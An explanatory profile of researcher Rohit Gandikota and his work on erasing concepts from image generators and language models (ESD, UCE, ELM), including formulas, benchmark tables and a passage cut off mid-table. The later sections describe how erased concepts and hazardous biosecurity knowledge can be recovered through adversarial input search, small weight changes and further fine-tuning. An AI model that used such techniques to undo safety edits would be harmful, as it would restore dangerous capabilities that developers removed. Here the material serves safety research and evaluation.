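# Rohit Gandikota: career and research on editing concepts in generative AI models

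## Who is Rohit Gandikota, and how did he come to David Bau's lab?

Rohit Gandikota is a doctoral researcher in computer science at Northeastern University in Boston, advised by David Bau, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. Gandikota works on generative AI models, which produce images or text, and he mostly studies ways to change a finished model directly instead of building a new one. He became known in 2023 for Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method that removes a chosen concept, such as a painter's style, from an image generator. Since then he has worked on editing many concepts at once (Unified Concept Editing, or UCE), on removing a field of knowledge from a language model (Erasure of Language Memory, or ELM), and on "sliders" that turn a single visual attribute up or down. Before graduate school he was a scientist at the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO).

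### Background: how the models work

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers used in those operations, often billions of them, and they determine what the model does. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the output is good, so nobody sets them by hand. Removing something from a model is a research problem because people generally can't point to a single weight that stores, for example, Van Gogh's style.

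A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, engineers mix a known amount of noise into a picture, have the network estimate that noise, and adjust the weights to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. During generation, the network estimates the noise at each step and the program removes some of it, until a clean picture remains. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that Gandikota used for ESD, does all this on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

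In Stable Diffusion, the user's prompt enters through the cross-attention layers, which connect its words to regions of the emerging picture. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ESD, illustrated this with two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car". The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, contributed in both cases. Editing cross-attention therefore affects a concept mainly through its name, while editing other layers can affect the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

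Guidance is a way of making the model follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without. The difference between them is roughly what the prompt adds, and the program multiplies that difference by a number, α:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + α × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

When α is 1, the formula returns the estimate made with the prompt. Values above 1 exaggerate the prompt's influence, and Gandikota and colleagues used 7.5 when they measured image quality. A negative α pushes the image away from whatever the prompt names, and ESD builds on this case.

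Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model for a narrow purpose, and it takes far less computation than retraining from scratch. ESD makes 1,000 small updates to the weights, whereas training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, further reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. Suppose a layer's weights form a 1,000 by 1,000 table, or a million numbers. An adapter of rank 4 has two tables, one 1,000 by 4 and the other 4 by 1,000, for a total of 8,000 numbers. The model adds their product to the original table. Multiplying the correction by a factor makes it stronger or weaker, and a factor of zero turns it off.

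Concept erasure means changing a model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. It targets the weights because a separate filter can be easy to remove. The first version of Stable Diffusion had one that blocked explicit images after the model had made them, but the code and weights were public, so users could disable it. Erasure also differs from machine unlearning in its older, narrower sense, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on particular examples. No one can list all the pictures from which a model learned what nudity looks like, so there is no known set of examples to remove.

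An erasure method also has to leave other concepts unchanged. In a talk to his lab, Gandikota (2026) pointed out that he could scramble the whole network and still report that he had removed the unwanted knowledge. Researchers call unwanted changes to other concepts interference and measure it alongside erasure.

### From satellite images to Northeastern

Rohit Gandikota's first degree was a BTech in electronics and communications engineering from the Indian Institute of Space Science and Technology, according to his Northeastern University profile. His homepage lists a full scholarship for the degree from India's Department of Space and a best research thesis award from the Indian National Academy of Engineering for his bachelor's thesis. He then joined the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) as an applied scientist, where he used neural networks to get more information from satellite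 images, mainly for flood management and disaster monitoring. He was publishing on generative models by 2020.

Gandikota earned an MS in artificial intelligence at Northeastern, where he wrote two papers with Nik Bear Brown in 2022. One of them, *DC-Art-GAN* (Gandikota and Brown, 2022), compared designs for making the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs) more stable, and used them to generate animal faces as digital art. GANs are an older kind of image generator in which one network makes pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

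The other paper was on diffusion models, which had begun to outperform GANs but were very slow to train. Training on 5,000 cat pictures at only 128 by 128 pixels took about 504 hours on one professional graphics card. In *Pro-DDPM*, Gandikota and Brown (2022) started with tiny images and a shallow network, then added layers and raised the resolution each time the model stopped improving. The early stages go quickly because small images have less detail, and each later stage starts from a network that has already learned the coarse structure. They faded new layers in gradually, since adding them all at once set the model back. Training became about three times faster, but generating a picture took as long as before because the finished network was the same as one trained the ordinary way. Nearly all of Gandikota's work since then starts from models that other people have already trained, rather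 than training them from scratch.

The sources do not quite agree on when Gandikota came to Northeastern University. The university says he joined in 2023, after working at ISRO, but both papers with Brown give Northeastern as his affiliation in 2022, and *Pro-DDPM* includes his university email address. In an older list of updates, Gandikota also records a $1,000 research grant for work on generative modelling, awarded at Northeastern's RISE conference, in an entry that comes before the acceptance of *Pro-DDPM*. The same list includes two talks he gave at a remote-sensing conference in Malaysia in July 2022, so his satellite work had not quite ended. He was therefore at Northeastern by 2022, most likely studying for his master's degree before starting his PhD in 2023. That explanation is an inference, because neither the profile nor the homepage gives years for his degrees or his job at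 ISRO.

### Bau's group and the editing of models

Bau runs a lab that studies the structure of deep networks and how to interpret it. He spent two decades as a software engineer at Microsoft, Google and elsewhere before turning to research, and earned his PhD at MIT in 2021 with a thesis on "dissecting" neural networks. The idea that matters most for Gandikota's work is that once researchers know where a network stores something, they can change it there.

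Bau had tried this on both images and text. In 2020 he and colleagues published a way to rewrite the rules inside a GAN. In 2022 he, Kevin Meng, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov published a method for locating and editing a fact in a GPT language model, and a 2023 follow-up edited many facts at once. Given a single sentence, such methods can change what a model states as fact, with little or no new training data.

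Gandikota and colleagues placed ESD in this line of work and explained how it differs. Earlier methods for image generators added things or changed how they looked, while ESD was meant to remove a concept, given only a short description of it. Unlike someone correcting a fact, who knows what the new answer should be, someone who deletes a painter's style has to decide what the model should draw when a user asks for that painter.

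Joanna Materzyńska shares first authorship of the ESD paper with Gandikota. She was a doctoral student at MIT under Antonio Torralba, who had earlier supervised Bau's PhD. In 2022 she, Torralba and Bau published work on separating a model's representation of words from its representation of pictures. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, another of the ESD paper's authors, wrote a master's thesis with Bau on interpreting diffusion models. Gandikota's homepage lists Torralba as an author of ESD and omits Fiotto-Kaufman, but the conference version, which is the better source, lists Gandikota, Materzyńska, Fiotto-Kaufman and Bau. The four thank Torralba for advice. Torralba later co-authored the first sliders paper.

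For UCE, Gandikota and Materzyńska worked with Hadas Orgad and Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. Belinkov had co-written both papers on editing facts. For ELM, Gandikota worked with colleagues in the group, fellow PhD student Sheridan Feucht and Samuel Marks, a postdoctoral researcher who has since moved to the AI company Anthropic.

Grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research, and the lighting company Signify supported Gandikota and Bau's work on ESD. The US Office of Naval Research paid part of Materzyńska's costs. The National Science Foundation did not fund the paper, but it does support the wider group. Bau directs the NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric, a $9 million project that gives researchers access to the internal workings of very large models.

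### Internships, recognition and present position

Gandikota interned at Adobe Research in 2024 and 2025, where his mentor was Nick Kolkin, a senior research engineer. According to Adobe Research (2025), this work led to SliderSpace, a method for finding out what an image generator can draw. Gandikota wrote the paper with Bau and with Kolkin, Zongze Wu, Richard Zhang and Eli Shechtman of Adobe.

Gandikota has received little press coverage. Apart from Adobe's article, he lists a CBS report by Christina Hager on ESD and UCE. In 2025 the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), one of the field's main conferences, named him an outstanding reviewer, an honour for the top 3%.

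Gandikota appears to still be a student. Introducing his lab talk on 10 April 2026, Bau said that Gandikota had "some time left in the PhD" and that the field had moved faster than the two of them expected when he started. Bau's CV, which dates from June 2026 or later, still lists him under PhD students advised, but this is weak evidence because the list doesn't mark anyone as having graduated. The CV also includes a new paper by the two of them, under review for a 2027 conference, on how models that handle both images and text look at what they describe.

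### Main papers

ML Anthology's index entry for Rohit Gandikota lists nine publications, some of them large collaborations in which he played a smaller part. It omits *Pro-DDPM* and his 2026 paper on distilled models, which are faster copies of diffusion models and make an image in very few steps. The table adds those two and leaves out the papers furthest from his main line of work. Kevin Lu, now also a PhD student of Bau's, led *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, and Gandikota is first author of the other papers in the table. NeurIPS is a general machine-learning conference, and the other venues specialise in computer vision.

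| Year | Venue | Paper | Result in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | BMVC | *Pro-DDPM* | Growing the network during training makes diffusion models train about three times faster |
| 2023 | ICCV | *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (ESD) | Fine-tuning against "nudity" cut images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134 on 4,703 test prompts |
| 2024 | WACV | *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE) | Solving an equation for the cross-attention weights edits many concepts at once, with no retraining |
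| 2024 | ECCV | *Concept Sliders* | Small adapters turn one visual attribute up or down, and users can combine them |
| 2025 | ICCV | *SliderSpace* | From a single prompt, the method finds many directions in which a model can vary its pictures |
| 2025 | NeurIPS | *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (ELM) | A language model's own judgements about text guide the removal of knowledge, and its writing stays fluent |
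| 2025 | NeurIPS | *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* | New tests bring back concepts that had seemed erased |
| 2026 | WACV | *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* | Distilled models lose variety mainly at the first step of generation |

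## How do his methods remove a concept from an image generator?

In 2023, Gandikota and his co-authors introduced two methods for removing a concept from an image generator. ESD fine-tunes the model away from the concept, and UCE calculates the new weights directly. They tested both mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that newer generators have since surpassed.

### The problem in 2023

In 2023, developers had no good way to keep explicit pictures out of an open model. Users could switch off a filter or Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that uses guidance to steer each picture away from unwanted content during generation. Retraining on cleaned data changed the model's weights, but it was very expensive and did not fully work. Gandikota and colleagues ran the 4,703 prompts from the I2P benchmark, which tend to produce inappropriate images, and checked the results with a nudity detector.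 Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Version 2.0, trained on filtered data, still produced 417, and some users suspected that the filtering had made its other pictures worse.

Artists also objected that a prompt such as "art in the style of" followed by a name could make a model imitate a living painter, and several had sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. An artist can "cloak" a new work by adding tiny changes to the image before posting it, which makes the style harder for a future model to learn. But cloaking can't remove a style that a model has already learned.

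### How ESD works

ESD makes a picture less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the unwanted concept:

new probability of a picture ∝ old probability ÷ (probability that the picture shows the concept)^η

The number η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities, but its noise estimates indicate which small changes would make a picture more likely. Gandikota and colleagues used that link, together with Bayes' rule, to turn the aim into a target for the noise estimate:

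target = ε(x,t) − η[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)]

Here x is a partly generated image, t is the current generation step, and c is the concept's name. The original model's noise estimate is ε(x,c,t) with the name as the prompt and ε(x,t) without it, so the difference in square brackets is what the name adds to the estimate. The whole expression is the guidance formula with α = −η.

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen while the program edits the other, and each update has four steps:

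1. The edited copy starts generating a picture of the concept and stops partway.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in that picture twice, with the concept's name and without it.
3. The program combines the two estimates into the target.
4. The program adjusts the edited copy's weights so that its estimate with the name moves closer to the target.

Suppose that, at one point in the picture, the frozen copy estimates 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it, so the name adds 0.3. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, so the edited copy learns to move as far from the concept as the original moved towards it. With η = 3, the target would be −0.7. Guidance widens the gap further when someone uses the model. At α = 7.5, the original's estimate would become 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, and the η = 1 copy's would become 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, provided its estimate without the name is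 still 0.2.

The method needs no collected pictures, because the model generates its own. Erasing a phrase also affects other phrases with the same meaning. Gandikota and colleagues erased five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", each from a separate copy of the model, and then asked for the tower by its usual name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited copies drew it in 38 on average.

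Users of Stable Diffusion could already do a similar subtraction during generation by typing a "negative prompt", but they could also leave it out. ESD builds the subtraction into the model's weights. The paper claimed that users could not get around it even with access to those weights, but later tests, including some of Gandikota's own, have contradicted that claim.

### Choosing which weights to edit

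The ESD paper describes two versions of the method. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, and ESD-u changes all the other layers.

ESD-x suits artistic styles. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase "Van Gogh", the painter's style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles changed little. ESD-u also removed features of Van Gogh's style from pictures imitating other artists.

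For nudity, that broad effect is an advantage, since many I2P prompts produce naked figures without mentioning nudity. In the benchmark's "sexual" category, automatic classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images. At η = 3, ESD-u reduced this to 12%, and ESD-x only to 23%. Gandikota and colleagues also used ESD-u to erase objects.

### How well ESD worked

Erasing "nudity" with ESD-u at η = 1 reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The comparison with Safe Latent Diffusion depends on the settings. At its strongest setting, Safe Latent Diffusion left 6% of images flagged in the "sexual" category, compared with 16% for ESD-u at η = 1 and 8% at η = 10.

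To test style removal, Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five real works by an artist and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. The test covered four contemporary artists and the manga series *Ajin: Demi-Human*.

| Image shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Imitation by the original model | 3.21 |
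| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Imitation after ESD-x erased the artist | 1.12 |
| Imitation with Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| Imitation with a negative prompt | 2.22 |

Raters found the original model's imitations about as convincing as real works by a similar artist. They also rated imitations of artists the researchers had not erased, where a high score means little interference. ESD-x scored 2.92, Safe Latent Diffusion 2.50 and negative prompts 2.44. There were only thirteen raters, but each gave about 170 ratings, and the differences between ESD-x and the other methods are far larger than the margins of error.

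Objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues made ten edited models, each with one class of object erased, and used an image classifier to check 500 pictures per class. On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, while recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" reduced recognition of French horns from 99.6% to 0.4%, but also lowered recognition of the other classes to 49.4%. Erasing "church" only reduced recognition of churches from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edited model removed the crosses but still generated the buildings.

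Raising η makes the erasure more thorough but the side effects worse. At η = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 3 the figures were 88% and 14%, and at η = 10 they were 92% and 34%. Going from 1 to 10 removed only 9 percentage points more of the nudity cases, but made the loss of accuracy almost five times as large.

### UCE replaces training with an equation

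ESD needs a training run for each edit, and repeated runs damage the model. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE; Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) avoids training by editing only the part of cross-attention that processes the prompt. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Each cross-attention layer has two tables of weights that multiply this embedding. One produces a "key", which determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and the other produces a "value", which determines what the word adds there. UCE calculates replacements for both tables.

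The user makes two lists, one of concepts to edit and one of concepts to keep. Each concept c on the edit list gets a target v, the output that the new table should give for it. UCE then looks for the table W that minimises

Σ(edit) ‖Wc − v‖² + Σ(keep) ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

where W₀ is the old table. The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their targets, and the second how far the kept concepts have moved. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the answer in one step:

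W = [Σ(edit) v cᵀ + Σ(keep) W₀ c cᵀ] × [Σ(edit) c cᵀ + Σ(keep) c cᵀ]⁻¹

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a table, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. If the two lists cover too few directions for an inverse to exist, UCE adds every axis of the embedding space to the keep list. The edit takes less than a minute.

For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "Van Gogh" at (1, 0) and "art" at (0, 1), and the old table left every embedding unchanged. The user wants to send "Van Gogh" to "art" and keep "art" fixed. The equation's first bracket is a table with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The second is the identity, which changes nothing, so W equals the first. W turns "Van Gogh" (1, 0) into "art" (0, 1) and leaves "art" unchanged.

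Suppose "Monet" is at (0.6, 0.8) and on neither list. W moves it to (0, 1.4), which is interference. If the user adds "Monet" to the keep list, the equation gives a table with rows (0.18, 0.24) and (0.82, 0.76). "Monet" now moves to (0.30, 1.10), half as far from its original position as before. But "Van Gogh" now only gets to (0.18, 0.82), short of "art", and "art" itself shifts to (0.24, 0.76). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves far more room, but the same compromise appears once the lists are long enough.

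UCE generalises two earlier methods, TIME and MEMIT. It becomes TIME if the keep list contains only the coordinate axes. Orgad, Belinkov and a colleague had developed TIME to change a model's default assumptions, such as roses being red. UCE becomes MEMIT, the 2023 method for editing many facts in a language model, when it is rewritten as a change to the old weights.

### Erasing, moderating and debiasing

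UCE uses the same equation for every kind of edit and changes only the target v. To erase an artist's style, it sets the target for the artist's name to the old table's output for a general word such as "art". To moderate a concept such as "nudity", it uses the output for an empty prompt.

Debiasing changes who appears in pictures of, say, doctors. The target is

v = W₀(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

where c is "doctor", each a is an attribute such as "male" or "female", and each α sets how much of that attribute to add. Nobody knows the right amounts in advance, so UCE finds them by trial. It generates test images, uses another model to classify them, adjusts the amounts and repeats the edit. Once a profession is within 5 percentage points of the desired ratio, it goes on the keep list so that later edits don't disturb it.

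### How well UCE worked

To see how many artists UCE could erase, Gandikota and colleagues erased some from a set of 1,000 and put the rest on the keep list. They measured general image quality with FID, which compares generated pictures with real photographs (lower is better). The original model scored 14.49.

| Artists erased | FID |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.37 |
| 50 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 72.40 |
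| 1,000 | 85.48 |

Image quality held up with as many as 100 artists erased but had collapsed by 500. Even at 100, the same prompt produced a visibly different picture than before, though it still matched the prompt. When erasing ten artists, Gandikota and colleagues had to protect about 500 others to keep interference with the remaining artists close to zero.

UCE also did better than ESD-u on the ten object classes, even without a keep list. Recognition of the erased class fell to 2.6%, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u, while recognition of the other classes stayed at 79.8%, compared with 63.2%. UCE was less effective at removing nudity, reducing it by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The ESD paper had reported 83% for ESD-u, so the percentages in the two papers are not directly comparable.

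To test debiasing, Gandikota and colleagues generated 250 images for each of 35 professions and measured how far the gender ratio was from 50–50, on a scale from 0 (equal) to 1 (all one gender). Their method lowered the average from 0.67 to 0.22, which means the less common gender's average share rose from about one person in six to two in five. TIME lowered the average to 0.44, or to 0.31 with a keep list added.

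The method worked less well for some professions than the average suggests. "Doctor" improved from 0.78 to 0.20, but "developer" only improved from 0.90 to 0.51. "Counselor", which had been nearly balanced, got worse, going from 0.06 to 0.40. Gandikota and colleagues judged racial diversity only by eye, because they considered automatic classification of race too unreliable. They also found that biases can combine. In the original model, the prompt "person" produced 50% men, and "successful person" produced 88%.

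A single model with all three kinds of edit did about as well as models with only one kind each. Its gender score was 0.27, and it produced 58% fewer nude images than the original model.

### Comparisons with newer methods

By 2025, other researchers were using ESD and UCE as standard comparisons, and some were studying why UCE breaks down on long lists of concepts. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced the breakdown to the kind of compromise in the "Monet" example. They proved that UCE's equation leaves some error on the kept concepts, and argued that this error builds up as the user erases more.

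They solve this by allowing only changes to the weights that have no effect on the kept concepts. In the two-number example, such a change exists if "art" is the only concept to keep. If "Monet" is on the list too, the two cover the whole plane and no change qualifies. Li and colleagues therefore drop concepts from the list that the edit would barely affect, so that some changes still qualify. Their method erases 100 concepts in five seconds.

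*ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar restriction and tested it by erasing 1,000 concepts. ESD, UCE and ACE all cut the nudity rate from 14% to about 2%, but image quality suffered least with ACE. FID, for which lower is better, rose from 14.37 for the original model to 90.81 with ESD, 69.17 with UCE and 47.36 with ACE. ACE's score still does not support the paper's description of its images as "indistinguishable" from the original's.

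*TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) tested each method by removing a single concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A vision-language model judged the results, which were averaged over the three or four concepts in each category. In the table, "erased" measures how well the method removed the target, and "related kept" measures how well the edited model still draws similar concepts, such as Impressionism after Van Gogh is removed. Higher is better for both. The unedited model's images matched the prompt 89% of the time.

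| Method | Objects: erased / related kept | Characters and celebrities: erased / related kept | Styles: erased / related kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 74% / 58% | 97% / 36% | 55% / 81% |
| ESD-x | 77% / 58% | 98% / 23% | 70% / 71% |
| UCE | 62% / 87% | 92% / 57% | 29% / 93% |
| TILDE | 97% / 72% | 99% / 64% | 88% / 76% |

UCE disturbs similar concepts less than ESD does, but it removes less and often leaves the target in place, especially when the target is a style. TILDE erases more than either, although UCE still preserves related objects and styles better. UCE did much worse on objects in this comparison than in its own paper, perhaps because George and colleagues used varied prompts, while the 2023 tests used one fixed phrase. As with ACE, the developers of the new method ran the comparison themselves.

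Many newer image generators, such as FLUX, have a different internal structure, and Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *MOSAIC* that older erasure methods do not carry over to them directly. ESD's formula does carry over, and they use it to train a low-rank adapter for FLUX. The target is still the estimate without the name minus η times what the name adds.

On 8 December 2025, Gandikota (2025) announced that UCE could also edit text-to-video models, and credited the extension to a contributor called Mamiglia. He said an edit takes about one second, compared with more than 30 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning, but gave no figures for how thoroughly it removes a concept.

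There is some reason to doubt this. Four months earlier, *VideoEraser* (2025) had argued that existing erasure methods could not easily be adapted to video. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) found that success in video models depends on editing the layers that represent the concept. It says that editing weights suppresses concepts more strongly and for longer than intervening during generation, but criticises existing methods for treating all layers alike or choosing them by a fixed rule.

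## Can a language model be made to forget, and is erased knowledge really gone?

After his work on image generators, Gandikota applied the idea behind ESD to text. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which removes a whole field of knowledge from a language model. They mainly targeted knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computers.

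Retraining on filtered data is very expensive, as it is for image generators. Training the model in reverse on the unwanted texts tends to damage everything else it has learned. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it processes those texts, which can make it write nonsense. Gandikota and colleagues argued that these methods don't clearly define how the model should behave afterwards. ELM aims to make it write like someone who doesn't know the field.

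### How ELM works

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one and repeating. These probabilities depend on the text so far. For example, technical words become more likely after a statement that the author is a specialist, and less likely after a statement that the author is a novice. Comparing the probabilities the model gives a passage after each statement shows whether the passage sounds more like an expert or a novice, so no separate classifier is needed.

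ELM uses that comparison to change the probabilities:

new probability of a word ∝ old probability × (novice probability ÷ expert probability)^η

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The ratio in brackets is proportional to the odds that a novice rather than an expert wrote the text. As in ESD, η sets the strength of the erasure. Unlike ESD, which only pushes the model away from the unwanted concept, ELM also moves it towards an alternative.

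Suppose the field is wine tasting, and the sentence "This wine has a lot of" can only end with "tannin" or "flavour". With η = 1, the calculation is:

| | "tannin" | "flavour" |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the expert opening | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the novice opening | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Original × novice ÷ expert | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| New probability (divided by the total, 2.5) | 0.04 | 0.96 |

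Gandikota and colleagues chose η = 500, which is far more drastic. If a word is only 1% less likely after the novice opening than after the expert one, its probability is divided by about 150 before rescaling. Nearly all the probability then goes to the word with the highest ratio, and the original model's probabilities hardly matter.

ELM trains the model to produce the new probabilities without either opening. The training combines up to three terms:

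- The erase term uses passages about the unwanted field, and pulls the edited model's probabilities towards the ones from the formula. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 short passages for biosecurity and 1,000 for cybersecurity.
- The retain term uses other passages, and pulls the edited model's probabilities towards the original model's.
- The fluency term uses continuations that the program generates with the formula, and trains the edited model to write similar ones. These continuations follow a stock sentence that suggests changing the subject.

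The training changes only low-rank adapters on some early layers, because earlier research had traced much of a model's factual recall to its early and middle layers. In Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, rank-4 adapters on layers 4 to 7 worked best. Fine-tuning all the weights in the chosen layers erased slightly more, but reduced the score on a general-knowledge test to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% for the adapters.

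### How well ELM worked

The main test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Gandikota and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many school and university subjects.

They measured fluency by having the edited model write about the erased field and calculating the text's perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. In the table, the ELM figures for Llama3-70B come from a version trained without the fluency term, which turned out to be unnecessary for the larger models.

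| Model | Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |
| Llama3-70B | Original | 82.4% | 54.8% | 77.7% | 2.8 |
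| | ELM | 32.1% | 28.0% | 75.7% | 4.3 |

ELM brought scores on hazardous subjects close to chance in all three models and lowered general-knowledge scores by about two percentage points. On Zephyr-7B, RMU erased almost as much and kept slightly more general knowledge, so ELM's advantage there was mainly fluency. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM erased much more but RMU had better perplexity, so the paper's general claim that ELM produces more fluent text than RMU doesn't hold for every model. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency, though, because repetitive text is easy to predict. RMU's developers made the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, while Gandikota and colleagues chose the settings for the Llama version themselves.

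Training Zephyr-7B with one term of the objective removed at a time showed what each term contributes. Without the erase term, the biosecurity score stayed at 64.8%. Without the retain term, the general knowledge score fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing. Without the fluency term, perplexity rose from 11.0 to 29.8 and the model produced gibberish when prompted about the erased field.

ELM also worked on a harmless subject, the Harry Potter novels. Llama-2-7B Chat's score on questions about the books fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, while its general-knowledge score fell from 47.0% to 45.3%. WhoIsHarryPotter, an earlier method designed for this task, reduced the Harry Potter score only to 58.6%, and RMU reduced it to 51.0%. A wider search for settings might have improved RMU's result, according to the paper.

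A model can hold information that doesn't show in its answers, so a low score on multiple-choice questions doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Gandikota and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from Zephyr-7B's internal activity. After ELM, the classifiers did little better than chance at every layer. An automated search for prompts that would recover the knowledge failed after more than 5,000 steps, although it succeeded against the original model within 200. Further training did restore some of the knowledge, raising the biosecurity score from 29.7% to 42.2%.

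The paper reports that ELM slightly lowered scores on safe subjects close to the erased ones, and it describes closely connected knowledge as the method's hardest problem. Edited models also sometimes write fluent but meaningless text. In one example, a model answered a question about a viral protein's role in cancer by rambling about computer viruses and the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*. The paper suggests that the method may change the probabilities too aggressively, which would fit with such a high η.

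Gandikota and his coauthors tested the removal of hazardous knowledge only in English. They warn that ELM could create "a false sense of security", because a model might retain harmful knowledge that their tests missed, and they say unlearning should not be the only safeguard.

### Was the erasure in image models permanent?

In 2023 Gandikota had been much more confident. In the abstract of the ESD paper, he and his colleagues wrote that the method removed concepts permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In the introduction they claimed only that users could not *easily* get around it. Their main results came from fixed sets of prompts that nobody had adapted to the edited models. Those results showed that ESD worked in ordinary use, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the abstract.

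Researchers at New York University soon contradicted the stronger claim. A 2024 study by Minh Pham, Chinmay Hegde and colleagues recovered supposedly erased concepts from models edited with seven methods, including ESD, according to NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school. Hegde concluded that once models have reliably learned concepts, "it is virtually impossible to fully excise any one concept from them". A separate study, *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), found that small changes to the weights often restored concepts erased by ESD, UCE and four other methods.

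Pham, Hegde and Niv Cohen, another author of the New York study, then worked with Gandikota and Bau on a broader evaluation, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the observation that a picture without a dog doesn't show that a model can no longer draw dogs, because diffusion models produce a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters. The paper describes two ways an edit could stop the word "dog" from producing a dog.

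In *avoidance*, the model can still generate dogs, but the edit stops the word "dog" from steering it towards them. In *destruction*, the word still steers the model towards dogs, but the edit has made pictures of dogs very unlikely whatever the prompt, so the model draws something similar instead. Destruction should be harder to undo and should do more damage to related concepts.

ESD's training procedure gives some reason to expect avoidance, although the aim was destruction. The training target applies only to the noise estimate the model makes when given the concept's name, so the edited model can match the target while keeping much of its ability to draw the concept.

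### Testing for avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three painters' styles. Besides ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE, they included RECE, which extends UCE's kind of direct calculation, and three methods that edit the model more forcefully:

- Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely.
- Task Vector trains a copy to draw the concept more often, then applies the resulting change to the weights in reverse.
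- STEREO looks for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them.

In separate groups of tests, Lu and colleagues searched for inputs that would bring the concept back, gave the model visual context, and altered the generation process. They also tracked what each model generated in place of the concept as the erasure became stronger. The final version of the paper added a test that uses a classifier to guide generation.

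The table gives results from the preprint. Each figure is the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. The unedited model scored about 78% on the target concepts.

| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, strongest input search | Erased concept, altered generation | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
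| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

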